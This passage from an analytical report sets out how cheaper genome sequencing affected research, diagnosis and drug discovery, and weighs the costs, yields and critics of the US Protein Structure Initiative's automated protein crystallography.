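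*DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) offers another independent check, with a price curve based on surveys and interviews with people in the industry. It reports that Ultima's earlier machine, the UG 100, can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, with about an hour of hands-on work to start a run. The report's latest data points for both price and productivity come from that machine, so they describe the best case.

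Consumers pay much more. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling a 30-fold genome with an interpreted report for $599. That price includes the seller's margin and services that neither NHGRI nor the machine makers count, such as explaining the results to the customer.

Cheaper data are of little use if they are worse, and some checks of quality exist. *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* checked software that finds genetic variants against a nearly complete genome of the same person. With Illumina reads at 35-fold coverage and a standard reference, 99.3 per cent of the variants the software reported were real, and it found 97.9 per cent of the real variants. That still left about 125,000 errors in one genome. Using 88 human genome sequences as the reference instead of one removed 5 per cent of these errors. The established short-read method produces errors on this scale, and a cheaper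 machine has to match its accuracy before its genome counts as the same product.

Some public data on Ultima's sequencing comes from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that produces well-studied DNA samples for testing sequencers. *Development and extensive sequencing of a broadly-consented Genome in a Bottle* describes runs on a UG 100, with DNA from a familiar reference person added to each as a control. Ultima supplied the tool that measured quality, and an Ultima-optimised program aligned the reads, so the check was only partly independent. The $60 claim is also for a newer machine, the UG200.

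### Joining list prices to NHGRI's series

NHGRI has not extended its series. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, in a copy archived in November 2026, still ends in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a successor, because so many companies now sell different kinds of genome that one curve can't represent them all. A graph that runs from 2001 to 2026 therefore has to use other sources for its last years, usually the lowest list price.

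The choice matters a great deal for the latest years. From $525 in May 2022 to Ultima's $60 in October 2026 there are 3.1 halvings, one every 17 months, which would mean that sequencing was again getting cheaper faster than Moore's law. Ending instead at the $270 of August 2025 gives one halving in 39 months, slower than Moore's law and not much different from the decade before. Even that may overstate the fall, since the $270 leaves out labour and overheads that the $525 includes. NHGRI warns that a price can be higher or lower than the underlying cost. A young company may sell below cost to win customers, and sellers may announce a price months before anyone can buy at it. The entry of new sellers makes a renewed fall after 2022 likely, but its speed is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

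The comparison over the full 25 years is much more reliable. Even the fall from $95.3 million to Human Longevity's $599 retail price is 160,000-fold, or 17 halvings, and the fall to Ultima's $60 is nearly 21 halvings. Moore's law would have given 12.5 halvings. Adjusting for general inflation, which NHGRI did not do, would add a little under one more. Any of these end prices supports the claim that reading a human genome became cheaper far faster than computing did.

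## What cheap sequencing sped up in biology and medicine

Cheaper sequencing affected research first, because laboratories began using sequencers to measure things other than genomes. Medicine has also benefited, but much more slowly, because diagnosing a disease or developing a drug requires a lot more than a genome.

### Sequencing as a general readout

A sequencer reads any DNA, including DNA made in a laboratory to record something else. It can therefore measure any experimental result that researchers can turn into DNA. Gene activity is the standard example. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. Researchers can use an enzyme to copy the RNA back into DNA and then sequence it. The number of reads from each gene shows roughly how active the gene was.

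Perturb-seq, a pooled single-cell screen, is among the most demanding uses of this idea. It shows what happens inside a cell when researchers switch off one gene, for thousands of genes in one experiment. It relies on CRISPR, a gene-editing system in which a short piece of RNA, the guide, leads a protein to a matching place in the genome. In many recent screens, the protein sits on the gene and hinders the cell from copying it into RNA, without cutting the DNA.

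1. The researchers choose their genes and design several guides for each, in case one fails.
2. They make DNA that encodes all the guides, mix it together and load it into viruses that carry it into cells. They add so few viruses that most infected cells take up a single guide.
3. Over the next few days the chosen gene becomes less active in each cell, and other genes respond.
4. A device encloses each cell in a droplet with a bead that carries many short DNA tags. All the tags on one bead share a barcode, a sequence that differs from bead to bead. Each tag also has a random sequence of its own.
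5. The cell breaks open and its RNA sticks to the tags. An enzyme copies the RNA into DNA that includes the tag, and the guide acquires the barcode too.
6. The researchers break the droplets, pool the DNA from all the cells and sequence it.
7. Software groups the reads by barcode, which brings together everything from one cell. The guide identifies the gene that the researchers switched off, and the other reads show how active the remaining genes were. The random sequences stop the software from counting one RNA molecule twice.
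8. The researchers compare cells that share a target gene with cells whose guide matches nothing in the genome.

All the genes share one dish and one sequencing run. Without barcodes, each gene would need its own dish, much as each DNA fragment once needed its own bacterial colony.

*Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (2026) describes a screen of 7,664 genes in CD4+ T cells, which help to coordinate the immune response. The screen started with 2.6 million cells and kept about 2.05 million after quality checks, a median of 402 for each gene. About 79 per cent of the guide RNAs measurably reduced the activity of their target gene. The average cell yielded 13,679 distinct RNA molecules, so the sequencers had to read at least 36 billion fragments. In 2004, when capillary sequencing cost a dollar a read, the reading alone would have cost $36 billion. Nobody could have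 done the experiment before, so there is no sensible speed-up figure for it.

The first Perturb-seq studies were small; one targeted 24 genes, according to *CRISPRing through time*. In June 2025 the drug company Xaira Therapeutics released data on eight million cells (Buntz, 2025, *Xaira releases 8-million-cell map of gene functions to fuel AI drug discovery*). In August 2026 a team led from Gladstone Institutes, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a screen of nearly 12,800 genes in T cells from blood donors. The team screened 33.4 million cells and kept 22 million.

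The effect of switching off a gene often depends on the kind of cell. Xaira Therapeutics' *Dataset* covers 25.6 million cells in seven settings and finds similar effects across them mainly for genes that run the basic machinery every cell needs. The Gladstone team found that the same genes worked together differently in resting and activated T cells. A screen in one cell type therefore poorly predicts results in another, which creates demand for more screens. Illumina announced in January 2026 that it would build an atlas of five billion cells over three years, and reports that it has sequenced more than 150 million so far. The first billion are supposed to cover 20,000 genes, switched both on and off, in 250 cell types. That is about 100 cells for each of ten million combinations, a quarter of the median in the 7,664-gene screen, so the atlas will probably miss many of the weaker effects.

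Screens on this scale produce catalogues of what genes do. It is too early to know how many treatments will come out of them.

### Biobanks and pathogens

Cheap sequencing also made it possible to read the genomes of whole populations. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, published the largest part of the genetic data from UK Biobank, a long-running study of about half a million British adults. Sequencing 490,640 genomes would have cost about $3.5 trillion at NHGRI's per-genome figure for October 2007, and about $260 million at its last figure, for 2022.

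Finding the participants was slower. According to *Biobanking as a Tool for Genomic Research*, UK Biobank recruited them between 2006 and 2010 and sent about 9.2 million invitations to get 502,625 people. *Neurodegenerative disease in C9orf72 repeat expansion carriers* puts the response rate at 5.5 per cent. For that study, researchers searched all the genomes for a stretch of repeated DNA that can cause neurodegenerative disease, which let them find carriers without starting from families in which someone was already ill. They needed hospital and death records to learn how many carriers fell ill. The participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, and faster machines cannot shorten the wait for diseases of old age to appear.

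Cheap sequencing has made it faster to track pathogens. Viruses and bacteria have short genomes, so the cost of reading one depends mostly on how many samples share a run. *Rapid in-country sequencing of whole virus genomes to inform rabies elimination programmes* reports a full cost of about £160 per rabies genome in early, half-empty runs and about £60 once 24 samples shared a run. Shipping a sample to Britain and sequencing it there cost about £205. Sequencing locally also avoids the shipping delay, which matters to vaccination teams deciding where to go next.

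Hospitals can also use sequencing to find out whether two infected patients caught the same strain. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 130 studies of sequencing in health care. Two of them calculated the cost of sequencing a bacterial genome in detail and arrived at €202 and $164. Australian studies based on hospitals in Queensland found that sequencing was likely to prevent infections and save money. If the results arrive in time, staff can isolate the right patients that week, without needing a drug trial first.

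### The costs around the sequencer

In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis warned that a genome could be cheap to sequence but expensive to interpret, which she described as "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis". *The cost and cost trajectory of whole‐genome analysis* (2017) still quoted her phrase. Few people had measured the cost of the whole process, which *Genome sequencing* (2013), a review of the economic evidence, called a "black box".

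In *The complete costs of genome sequencing*, Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) itemised the costs of sequencing at a British National Health Service laboratory in Oxford that handled 399 samples a year. They recorded the staff time, chemicals and equipment used at every step, from receiving a sample to storing the results. A rare-disease case usually meant sequencing a patient and both parents, because comparing their DNA lets software discard many harmless variants. Each case cost £7,050, or £5,875 before overheads.

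| Stage | Cost per family of three | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and preparing samples | £492 | 8% |
| Sequencing, including the machine | £4,659 | 79% |
| Analysis and interpretation | £429 | 7% |
| Reporting and storage | £294 | 5% |

Analysis cost far less than $100,000, and sequencing still dominated. In the bottleneck formula f is therefore 0.79, and sequencing that cost a tenth as much would have made the case 3.5 times cheaper:

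1 / (0.21 + 0.79/10) = 3.5

If sequencing had been free, the case would have been 4.8 times cheaper and would still have cost £1,216. At a list price of $100 a genome, three genomes cost about £240 at the study's exchange rate. If nothing else had changed, the case would then cost about £1,460, and halving the price of sequencing again would save only 8 per cent. A hospital laboratory therefore has much less to gain from the next price fall than it had from those after 2016.

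The calculation understates the cost of analysis, because the £429 covers only the routine part. Laboratory staff checked genes that doctors already linked to the patient's condition, which took a clinical scientist nearly 12 hours per family. If those genes explained nothing, staff began a more open-ended search, which Schwarze and colleagues left out of their main estimate. That search is probably closer to what Mardis had in mind.

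Ultima claims that one of its machines can sequence 60,000 genomes a year, enough for 20,000 families of three. At Oxford's 2016 pace of about 12 hours per family, interpreting those genomes would take about 238,000 hours, or a year's work for some 144 clinical scientists. Better software has presumably cut the time per family since then, but it would have to cut it a great deal for interpretation to keep up with sequencing.

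Costs outside the laboratory are easy to overlook. *Should Scotland provide genome-wide sequencing for the diagnosis of rare developmental disorders?* gives the cost of a single appointment with a genetics consultant as £396, about the same as NHGRI's last figure for producing a whole genome.

*Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026), a costing from Heidelberg, priced the sequencing of a tumour's DNA and RNA together with the patient's normal DNA. Including holiday cover and spare equipment, each case cost €7,611 in a centre that handled 300 patients a year and €3,860 in one that handled 2,000. The flow cell, the surface on which the DNA clusters grow, cost €2,060 per patient in both.

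That is far more than the price of a $100 genome, and much of the difference comes from the tumour samples. Hospitals preserve tumours in formalin and wax, which damages DNA, and the Heidelberg laboratory found that only 44 per cent of the sequence it paid for counted towards coverage. It also needed 100-fold coverage of the tumour, because the samples include some healthy cells, and 30-fold coverage of the normal DNA. The price per base had fallen much as the manufacturers claim, but one patient used about as much raw sequence as ten ordinary genomes at 30-fold coverage, at a little over €200 each.

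Sequencing materials made up 65 per cent of the cost of a cancer case in Oxford. The flow cell made up 39 per cent in the version of the Heidelberg costing most like Oxford's, with 300 patients and most staff paid by the minute. The shift is in the direction the formula predicts, but its size is uncertain because the two laboratories offered somewhat different tests. The Heidelberg figures also leave out the meetings where specialists decide on treatment. Such omissions are common. *Micro-costing of genetic and genomic testing in oncology* (2026) found that cost studies often exclude data analysis or include it in overheads.

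When each sample needs little sequencing, labour is already the main expense. Norwegian laboratories that tested tumours for a selected set of genes spent $2,944 per sample, with staff costing slightly more than materials, according to *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine*. A German survey that identified insects by their DNA is an extreme case. *Upscaling biodiversity monitoring* puts its cost at about €46 per sample, including €4.85 for sequencing, so free sequencing would have cut the cost by only about 11%. Sorting the insects by size and grinding them up took about 800 of the 1,030 working hours. A machine that did those two jobs ten times faster would have made the laboratory work 3.3 times faster.

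### Diagnosing rare disease

Patients with rare inherited diseases have benefited most directly. Many of these diseases come from a change in one gene, and a family may spend years on single-gene tests before anyone finds it. According to *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health*, a laboratory can now read a patient's genome in as few as five hours, fast enough to guide the care of a critically ill baby.

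England's 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced the genomes of people with cancer or a suspected rare disease. According to McElwee and colleagues, it led the National Health Service to adopt genome sequencing for some of these conditions. Its rare-disease pilot, which covered 2,183 families and reported results in 2021, found a genetic diagnosis for 25 per cent of patients, while most remained undiagnosed. The rate was 40 to 55 per cent for patients with intellectual disability or with hearing or vision disorders. About a quarter of the diagnoses, representing about 6 per cent of all patients, immediately affected the care of the patient or a relative. A diagnosis can also end a long round of tests and inform decisions about further children, but most of these diseases have no specific treatment.

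More sequence data alone would not help many undiagnosed patients. Their genomes contain millions of differences from the reference, and it is hard to tell which one matters, or whether a single gene is to blame at all. Doctors learn this by finding other patients with the same variant and similar symptoms, which takes shared records and time. Cheaper sequencing helps indirectly by adding genomes to the collections they search.

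The evidence on value for money is fairly good. Six studies in McElwee and colleagues' review compared the cost of diagnostic sequencing with its effect on the length and quality of patients' lives, and each found some form of sequencing cost-effective for at least one group of patients. The Dutch studies of this kind found that whole-genome sequencing was not yet cost-effective for choosing cancer treatments but could become so if its price fell.

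### Genetic evidence and new drugs

Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the drug's target. Only about 10 per cent of the drug programmes that enter clinical trials lead to an approved drug. If people born with an altered version of a gene are more or less likely to get a disease, a drug that acts on that gene's protein may affect the disease too, so companies should be able to use such genetic evidence to choose better targets.

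Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested the idea on past programmes. From a commercial database they took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000. From genetic databases they took 81,939 links between a gene and a disease or other trait. A drug programme had genetic support if its target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated

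relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) / (share of unsupported programmes that succeed)

where success means getting from the first phase of clinical trials to the market. The result was 2.6. It was 3.7 when the support came from diseases caused by a single gene, and it exceeded 2 in 11 of 17 areas of medicine. Genetic support made the most difference in the second and third phases, when trials test whether a drug works.

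King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence more than doubled the chance of approval when the responsible gene was clear. Trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support, according to *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*.

These comparisons cover past programmes, and researchers found most of the genetic support after the programmes had begun. Statins were already in use when genome studies identified the gene for their target, as *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* points out. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore considers it unclear how much a company would raise its odds of success if it used genetics to choose its targets from the start. King and colleagues found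 that the advantage held prospectively for single-gene diseases, but the question is more open for common diseases.

The 2.6 figure also applies only to targets that had already reached trials, and is a poor guide to the odds for a gene newly found in a genetic study. Two large studies raised the number of genes linked to type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862. Only 2 of the 645 new genes were targets of diabetes drugs already on the market, compared with 4 of the 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes.

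Cheap sequencing deserves only part of the credit. Minikel and colleagues left out studies that sequenced their participants, except for one collection of protein-coding sequences. Most large genetic studies of common diseases have used chips that test a few hundred thousand chosen positions in the genome. Researchers relied on earlier sequencing to choose those positions, but the price of the chips is separate from the price of sequencing a genome.

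The effect on the number of new drugs has been small so far because few programmes have genetic support. Of the pairs that reached clinical trials, 6.9 per cent had it. If 10 per cent of all programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of about 23 per cent with genetic support and 9 per cent without it. The overall success rate would then be only about a tenth higher than if no programme had genetic support. This assumes that the support causes the success, which the study design cannot prove.

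### Delay or a new bottleneck

Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval. At that pace, discoveries made while sequencing prices fell steeply from 2007 to 2011 would lead to first trials between 2020 and 2024 and approved drugs between 2028 and 2032. Most of the gene–disease links in the databases are newer, so drugs based on them might not arrive until the 2040s. Most drugs inspired by cheap sequencing have therefore not had time to appear, so the small number of new medicines in 2026 is not evidence that it failed.

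Delay cannot be the whole explanation, though. If companies were turning to genetically supported targets and only the trials took time, genetic support should be more common among active programmes than among abandoned ones. The shares are 4.8 and 4.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Even for targets that companies know how to reach with a drug and that have at least one genetically supported use, they have pursued 17 unsupported uses for every supported one. Some of this neglect is reasonable, because many proteins have nowhere for a drug to bind, and some genetic findings call for raising a protein's activity, which is generally harder than blocking it.

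On balance, the evidence suggests that cheap sequencing shifted the constraint on drug development to working out what a gene does, finding a molecule that acts on it and running the trials, and that these steps largely explain the long delay. In rare-disease diagnosis, cheaper sequencing cut costs a great deal, but the remaining cases are held up by interpretation. Laboratory research and the tracking of pathogens gained quickly because the sequence was most of what people needed to know.

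Larger genetic studies can still help drug makers, because genetic support raises a drug's chance of success more when it is clearer which gene is responsible. But Minikel and colleagues already count about 102,000 gene-disease pairs with genetic support, and companies have taken about one in ninety of them into clinical trials.

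## Automated protein crystallography

A DNA sequencer repeats one chemical procedure on fragments that behave much alike, whereas proteins differ in almost every property that matters experimentally. Finding a protein's structure by crystallography also takes a series of different steps, any of which can fail. In 2000 the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the National Institutes of Health, launched the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which funded a group of centres to automate the whole series. The PSI ran until 2015 and left unusually good records of what the automation cost, what it produced and who thought it worthwhile.

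### From gene to structure

The work starts with cloning, in which the laboratory copies a gene and puts it into a small ring of DNA that bacteria will take up. In expression, the bacteria use the gene to make the protein, ideally in large amounts and dissolved in the cell rather than clumped together. The Joint Center for Structural Genomics, a PSI centre in California, found existing cloning techniques too expensive for its budget and developed its own, according to *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (2010). It also cloned related genes from other species and shortened versions of the original gene, because one of them might work better. Staff tested each version in a tiny culture before growing a large batch.

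Purification separates the protein from the thousands of others in the cell. Researchers usually extend the gene so that every copy of the protein carries a short tag, which sticks to beads in a column while everything else washes through. The same tag works on very different proteins, so a robot can purify many of them with the same procedure, provided they stay dissolved.

Growing crystals is still largely trial and error, because nobody can reliably predict which mixture of salts, buffers and polymers will make a given protein crystallize. *20 years of crystal hits* (Lynch, Snell and colleagues, 2023) describes a centre in Buffalo, New York, that did this work for several PSI groups. The centre tests each protein in 1,536 mixtures on a single plate. Robots add protein solution to the whole plate in 10 to 15 minutes, using only a fifth of a microlitre per well because protein is scarce.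 The robots do not make the crystals grow any faster, and cameras photograph the wells for six weeks.

The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring in which fast-moving electrons give off beams far brighter than a laboratory source can. Setting up a crystal in the beam used to take hours of adjustment. By 2005 robots could collect data from up to 96 crystals without a pause (Service, *Structural Genomics, Round 2*, 2005). In 2007 about three-quarters of the users of Stanford's synchrotron were collecting data remotely from their home laboratories (NIGMS, *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, 2007).

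Phasing comes next. The crystal is a three-dimensional grid of identical units, and software calculates the density of electrons at each point of one unit by adding up waves, one for each spot in the X-ray pattern:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) × Σ A × cos(2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ)

Here ρ is the density at the point (x, y, z), V is the volume of the unit, and h, k and l are whole numbers that identify the spot. The amplitude A comes from the spot's brightness. The phase φ is the missing quantity that Perutz recovered with mercury. A common modern method is to grow the bacteria on a form of the amino acid methionine with selenium in place of sulphur, so that the protein already contains heavy atoms. Selenium absorbs X-rays strongly at certain wavelengths. Tuning the beam to these wavelengths changes the spots slightly, and software uses the changes to locate the selenium atoms and work out the phases.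 If someone has already solved a similar protein, its structure can supply approximate phases instead.

In model building, software fits the chain of amino acids into the electron density and adjusts the positions of the atoms until the diffraction pattern they would produce matches the measured one as closely as possible. By 2007 several programs, some funded by the PSI, could quickly turn raw data into a structure for many proteins, though not for the most difficult ones.

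Together, these advances could shorten a project from years to months. In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues at Yale spent more than two years on GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008 he headed the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, a PSI centre that was solving about 180 structures a year. He told Science (2008) that something as complex as GroEL would now take about two months.

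### The cost of a structure

Service reported that the PSI's nine pilot centres solved 77 structures in their first year and 350 in their fourth, while the average cost per structure fell from $670,000 to $180,000. Multiplying these figures gives spending of about $52 million in the first year and $63 million in the fourth. The cost per structure therefore fell mainly because output rose more than fourfold while spending rose only slightly, and the first-year figure included buying and installing the robots.

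| Who and when | Cost per structure |
|---|---|
| PSI centres, first year | $670,000 |
| PSI centres, fourth year | $180,000 |
| PSI centres, February 2004 to January 2005 | $138,000 |
| Midwest Center, same twelve months | $67,000 |
| Ordinary laboratories, NIGMS estimate | $250,000 to $300,000 |

The figures for 2004 to 2005 come from Chandonia and Brenner (2006), *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, the most careful comparison from those years. Both worked at one of the pilot centres, though their results for the PSI are mixed. They point out that NIGMS never published the method behind its estimate for ordinary laboratories, which is the least reliable figure in the table and the one its most important comparison depends on.

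The PSI's proteins were also smaller and simpler. Its centres rarely solved complexes of several different protein chains, while the average structure from other laboratories contained 1.4 different chains. In the last year studied, the PSI's costs per structure were 46 to 59 per cent of those elsewhere. Its costs per amino acid were 66 to 85 per cent of those elsewhere that year, but slightly to moderately higher over the whole pilot phase. Automation had cut costs by 2005, but after adjusting for protein size, the saving was closer to a quarter than a half.

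The PSI looked better when judged by its main goal, finding structures unlike any already known. Chandonia and Brenner counted a structure as novel if less than 30 per cent of its sequence matched that of any solved protein. PSI centres spent an average of $364,000 on each novel structure, compared with between $532,000 and $1.9 million in ordinary laboratories. But ordinary laboratories seldom looked for novelty. They often solved a known protein again with a different molecule attached, to test an idea about how the protein worked.

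Thomas Steitz's laboratory at Yale is a more demanding comparison for the PSI centres than the average traditional laboratory. It ran on about $1.5 million a year, compared with $5.7 million for the average PSI centre, and its structures cost about $166,000 each. Many were enormous, including the large subunit of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells. The average entry had 12 different protein chains, so each chain cost about $14,000, less than a quarter of the Midwest Center's cost. That figure understates Steitz's costs because it counts the same ribosomal proteins again each time his group solved another version of the ribosome. Counting only novel chains largely closes the gap, since his 31 cost about $245,000 each. A very good traditional laboratory could therefore roughly match a PSI centre on price while working on much harder problems.

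Chandonia and Brenner also compared 104 structures from large-scale centres worldwide with 104 random structures from other laboratories, all from the same twelve months of 2001 and 2002. By late 2005, other papers had cited the centres' structures an average of 11 times each and the other laboratories' structures 21 times. The medians were 4 and 11.5. A third of the centres' structures had no published paper, compared with six of the 104 others. The two groups' costs per citation were about the same, so the centres had no cost advantage by this measure, although citations are a crude measure and three years is a short time.

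The cost per structure at the large centres continued to fall, and by 2008 PSI supporters put it at about $66,000, according to *Science*. The average for the whole programme was much higher, because it also paid for technology development, beamlines and smaller specialised centres. The two phases up to 2010 had a total budget of $765 million and produced about 5,000 structures, or roughly $150,000 each. According to a 2016 review by Grabowski, Niedzialkowska and colleagues, also called *The impact of structural genomics*, similar programmes worldwide spent about $2 billion on over 13,500 structures, which is almost the same average.

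### Four steps at 45 per cent

Robots let the centres attempt far more proteins, but each attempt was about as likely to fail as before. An analysis of the centres' public target lists, *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004), found that a protein had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through each of four steps: cloning, expression, purification and crystallization. The chance of getting through all of them is

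0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.041

Of 100 proteins, 45 get through cloning, 20 through expression, 9 through purification and 4 through crystallization. About 80 per cent of those with X-ray data then yield a structure, which leaves three. This estimate fits the range Service gives for the PSI centres, 2 to 10 per cent of targets.

Because losses are spread so evenly across the four steps, no single improvement does much. Perfect crystallization would raise the overall yield from 4 per cent to 9. Raising the success rate of every step from 45 to 60 per cent would bring the yield to 13 per cent, but it would take four separate advances. Genome centres had a similar problem with their long chains of steps, but they could fix it with quality control, because the same chemistry worked on every fragment and failures usually came from human or machine error. Quality control helps less with proteins,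 because a protein that clumps inside bacteria will probably clump again even when the procedure is repeated without error.

Once a protein crystallized, the later steps usually succeeded. Lynch and colleagues describe a study of 679 samples in which 196 gave usable starting conditions, and 157 of those (80 per cent) went on to yield structures. Automated beamlines and software had made these easier, later steps fast, but most proteins never reached them.

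The PSI's scientists disagreed about how much the low yield mattered. Raymond Stevens of the Scripps Research Institute, who worked on automating crystallography, told Service that it was a reason to delay mass production until the technology improved. Thomas Terwilliger, who led a PSI centre that studied tuberculosis, replied that if one member of a protein family failed, another usually worked.

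Terwilliger's answer works well if any member of the protein family will do. DNA sequencing relies on the same principle, since a machine can lose some fragments as long as others cover the same stretch of the genome. But the approach is little use to someone studying a particular human protein if studying a related bacterial protein would not settle their question. Choosing whichever proteins work also affects which structures get solved. The California centre's first 1,000 structures were overwhelmingly bacterial, because its staff had built and tested the pipeline on bacterial proteins.

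### The panel's verdict and Petsko's objection

In 2007 NIGMS asked a panel of nine scientists, chaired by the structural biologist Janet Smith, to assess the PSI. Their verdict was mixed, but they judged it a success as an engineering project. The centres had built a pipeline that few people in 2000 could be sure was possible, and had solved 2,700 structures with it. These structures were as accurate as those from individual laboratories, and 71 per cent of the centres' protein chains were novel, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere. The panel also praised the PSI's technology, particularly at beamlines, where outside scientists were already using it.

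As an investment in biomedical research, the panel judged the large centres "not cost-effective". Its case had several parts:

- The goal kept receding. A recent analysis had sorted over 10 million protein sequences into some 300,000 clusters, of which roughly 10,000 contained a protein of known structure. The PSI had contributed about 15 per cent of those, or half of one per cent of all clusters, and new genomes were adding clusters all the time.
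- A known structure was supposed to serve as a template from which software could model its relatives. The models were too rough to show how most of those relatives worked, and drug designers needed the structure of the actual target or something very close to it.
- Most of the structures came without any knowledge of what the protein did. Proteins work in complexes, change shape and bind other molecules, and the pipeline captured little of this.
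- Few biologists outside the field knew about the structures or could use them. The centres had stepped up production without stepping up their efforts to share the results.

The panel's estimate of the PSI's share of the funding was less well supported. The programme had cost $85 million a year, which was 19 per cent of the total when combined with $370 million from other major sources. The panel raised this to 31 per cent by assuming that only half of the other money paid for solving structures. Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that the four large centres together cost about $40 million a year.

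Gregory Petsko, a structural biologist at Brandeis University, had gone further that summer in *An idea whose time has gone* (Petsko, 2007). He argued that solving structures was not the slow part of most good projects, and that "the bottlenecks are usually biochemical". If a group spends five years on a protein and six months of that on X-ray data and calculations, f in the bottleneck formula is 0.1, and a machine that did this part instantly would make the project only 1.11 times faster. Robots for the earlier steps would help more, but Petsko thought the PSI's methods left most of the biochemical problems unsolved. The panel broadly agreed, and called the production of soluble protein the field's narrowest bottleneck.

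Petsko also argued that the wrong structure could mislead. The leukaemia drug Gleevec binds to the closed shape of its target enzyme, but the only structure available during the drug's development showed the open shape. He estimated that the PSI's $60 million a year would pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

His claim that the PSI had produced few widely shared methods is harder to accept, because so many crystallographers relied on automated beamlines by then. The panel's narrower criticism is more convincing. Methods for cloning, expression and purification had spread much less, and most projects failed at those steps.

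### The replies

Berg accepted that the PSI should have done more to share its results, but disputed the argument about the receding goal. Most of the new protein families had only one or a few known members, while most new sequences fell into existing families. A few thousand well-chosen structures could therefore cover a large share of proteins, even if they covered hardly any of the families. He added that about 35 per cent of PSI structures were of proteins with experimentally tested functions, and another 45 per cent were of proteins with functions assigned by computer. A rough model was also enough for some purposes, such as seeing where in a protein a patient's mutation falls.

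The centres' leaders made related arguments to Science. Guy Montelione, who led the PSI's northeastern centre, said that each structure from a large protein family made it possible to model many related proteins. By one estimate, the PSI's novel structures allowed more than 40,000 models that nobody could have built otherwise. Ian Wilson, head of the California centre, said that the benefits would be much greater in two or three years. John Moult, who ran a regular contest in structure prediction, called the panel's complaint about the accuracy of modelling a red herring, because improving the methods had never been one of the PSI's stated aims. David Baker of the University of Washington was using the whole archive of structures, including the PSI's, to design new proteins, a use he thought nobody had anticipated.

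Berg also doubted that ending the programme would help its critics. The money would return to the institute's general budget, and he estimated that the share going to individual structural biology grants would rise from 6.3 per cent to perhaps 6.7 per cent. Former PSI scientists would also compete for those grants. This answered researchers who hoped to receive the PSI's money, but not Petsko, who wanted more grants for investigators in general.

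The critics had the stronger case on what biologists had gained by 2008. Smith observed that when the Human Genome Project released its data, nobody needed to ask whether it had been worthwhile. Biologists could search the genome for a gene the same afternoon, but they usually needed years of further experiments to make sense of the structure of an unfamiliar bacterial protein. The PSI's defenders asked for time, and they were partly right, though for a reason the debate hardly touched on. The structures later helped train programs that predict protein shapes.

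### The end of the PSI and the plateau

In 2010 the PSI changed direction, and its centres began working with biologists on proteins the biologists had chosen, including complexes and proteins embedded in cell membranes. Three years later NIGMS announced it would wind the programme down. Its advisers had concluded that the PSI was successful but had run its course, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* (2013). Budgets were tight, and NIH was rejecting more than 80 per cent of competitive grant applications. Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, regretted that the programme was closing just as the new phase was becoming productive. Funding ended in July 2015.

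Lynch and colleagues put the PSI's total output at 6,920 structures, while Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, put it at more than 9,400. The lower figure is probably right, because the PSI centres in Michalska and Joachimiak's own table of the 20 largest programmes add up to only about 6,900. Both figures are below the original target of 10,000 in ten years.

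Japan's Protein 3000 project promised 3,000 structures in five years and delivered 3,199, according to *The evolution of structural genomics*. It was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and critics objected to how the money was shared out. Many of the proteins had no known function, so the project's effects were slow to appear.

The PSI directly produced a small share of the field's output. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of experimentally determined structures, and RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists how many X-ray structures it has released each year.

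| Year | X-ray structures released | Change over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,067 | |
| 2000 | 2,236 | 2.1 times |
| 2006 | 5,509 | 2.5 times |
| 2012 | 8,141 | 1.5 times |
| 2018 | 9,853 | 1.2 times |
| 2024 | 9,196 | 0.9 times |

From 2001 to 2015 the archive released about 90,500 X-ray structures, of which the PSI supplied about 7 per cent. The number was already doubling about every six years before the PSI began. The PSI's robots and software must have helped other laboratories too, but nobody can say by how much, because brighter synchrotrons, better cloning methods and freezing crystals to protect them from the beam were spreading at the same time for other reasons.

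The number of X-ray structures released each year has barely grown since about 2016. The archive released 9,921 that year and 10,084 in 2025, with a peak of 11,194 in 2020, when laboratories were rushing to study the new coronavirus. Beamlines did not get slower, but many groups now study large complexes with electron cryo-microscopy, which needs no crystals, and this partly explains the plateau. Lynch and colleagues still call the search for crystallization conditions a key bottleneck after decades of effort. The plateau would make sense if the supply of good crystals, and of scientists with a reason to grow them, had become the limit.

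### One crystal, hundreds of molecules

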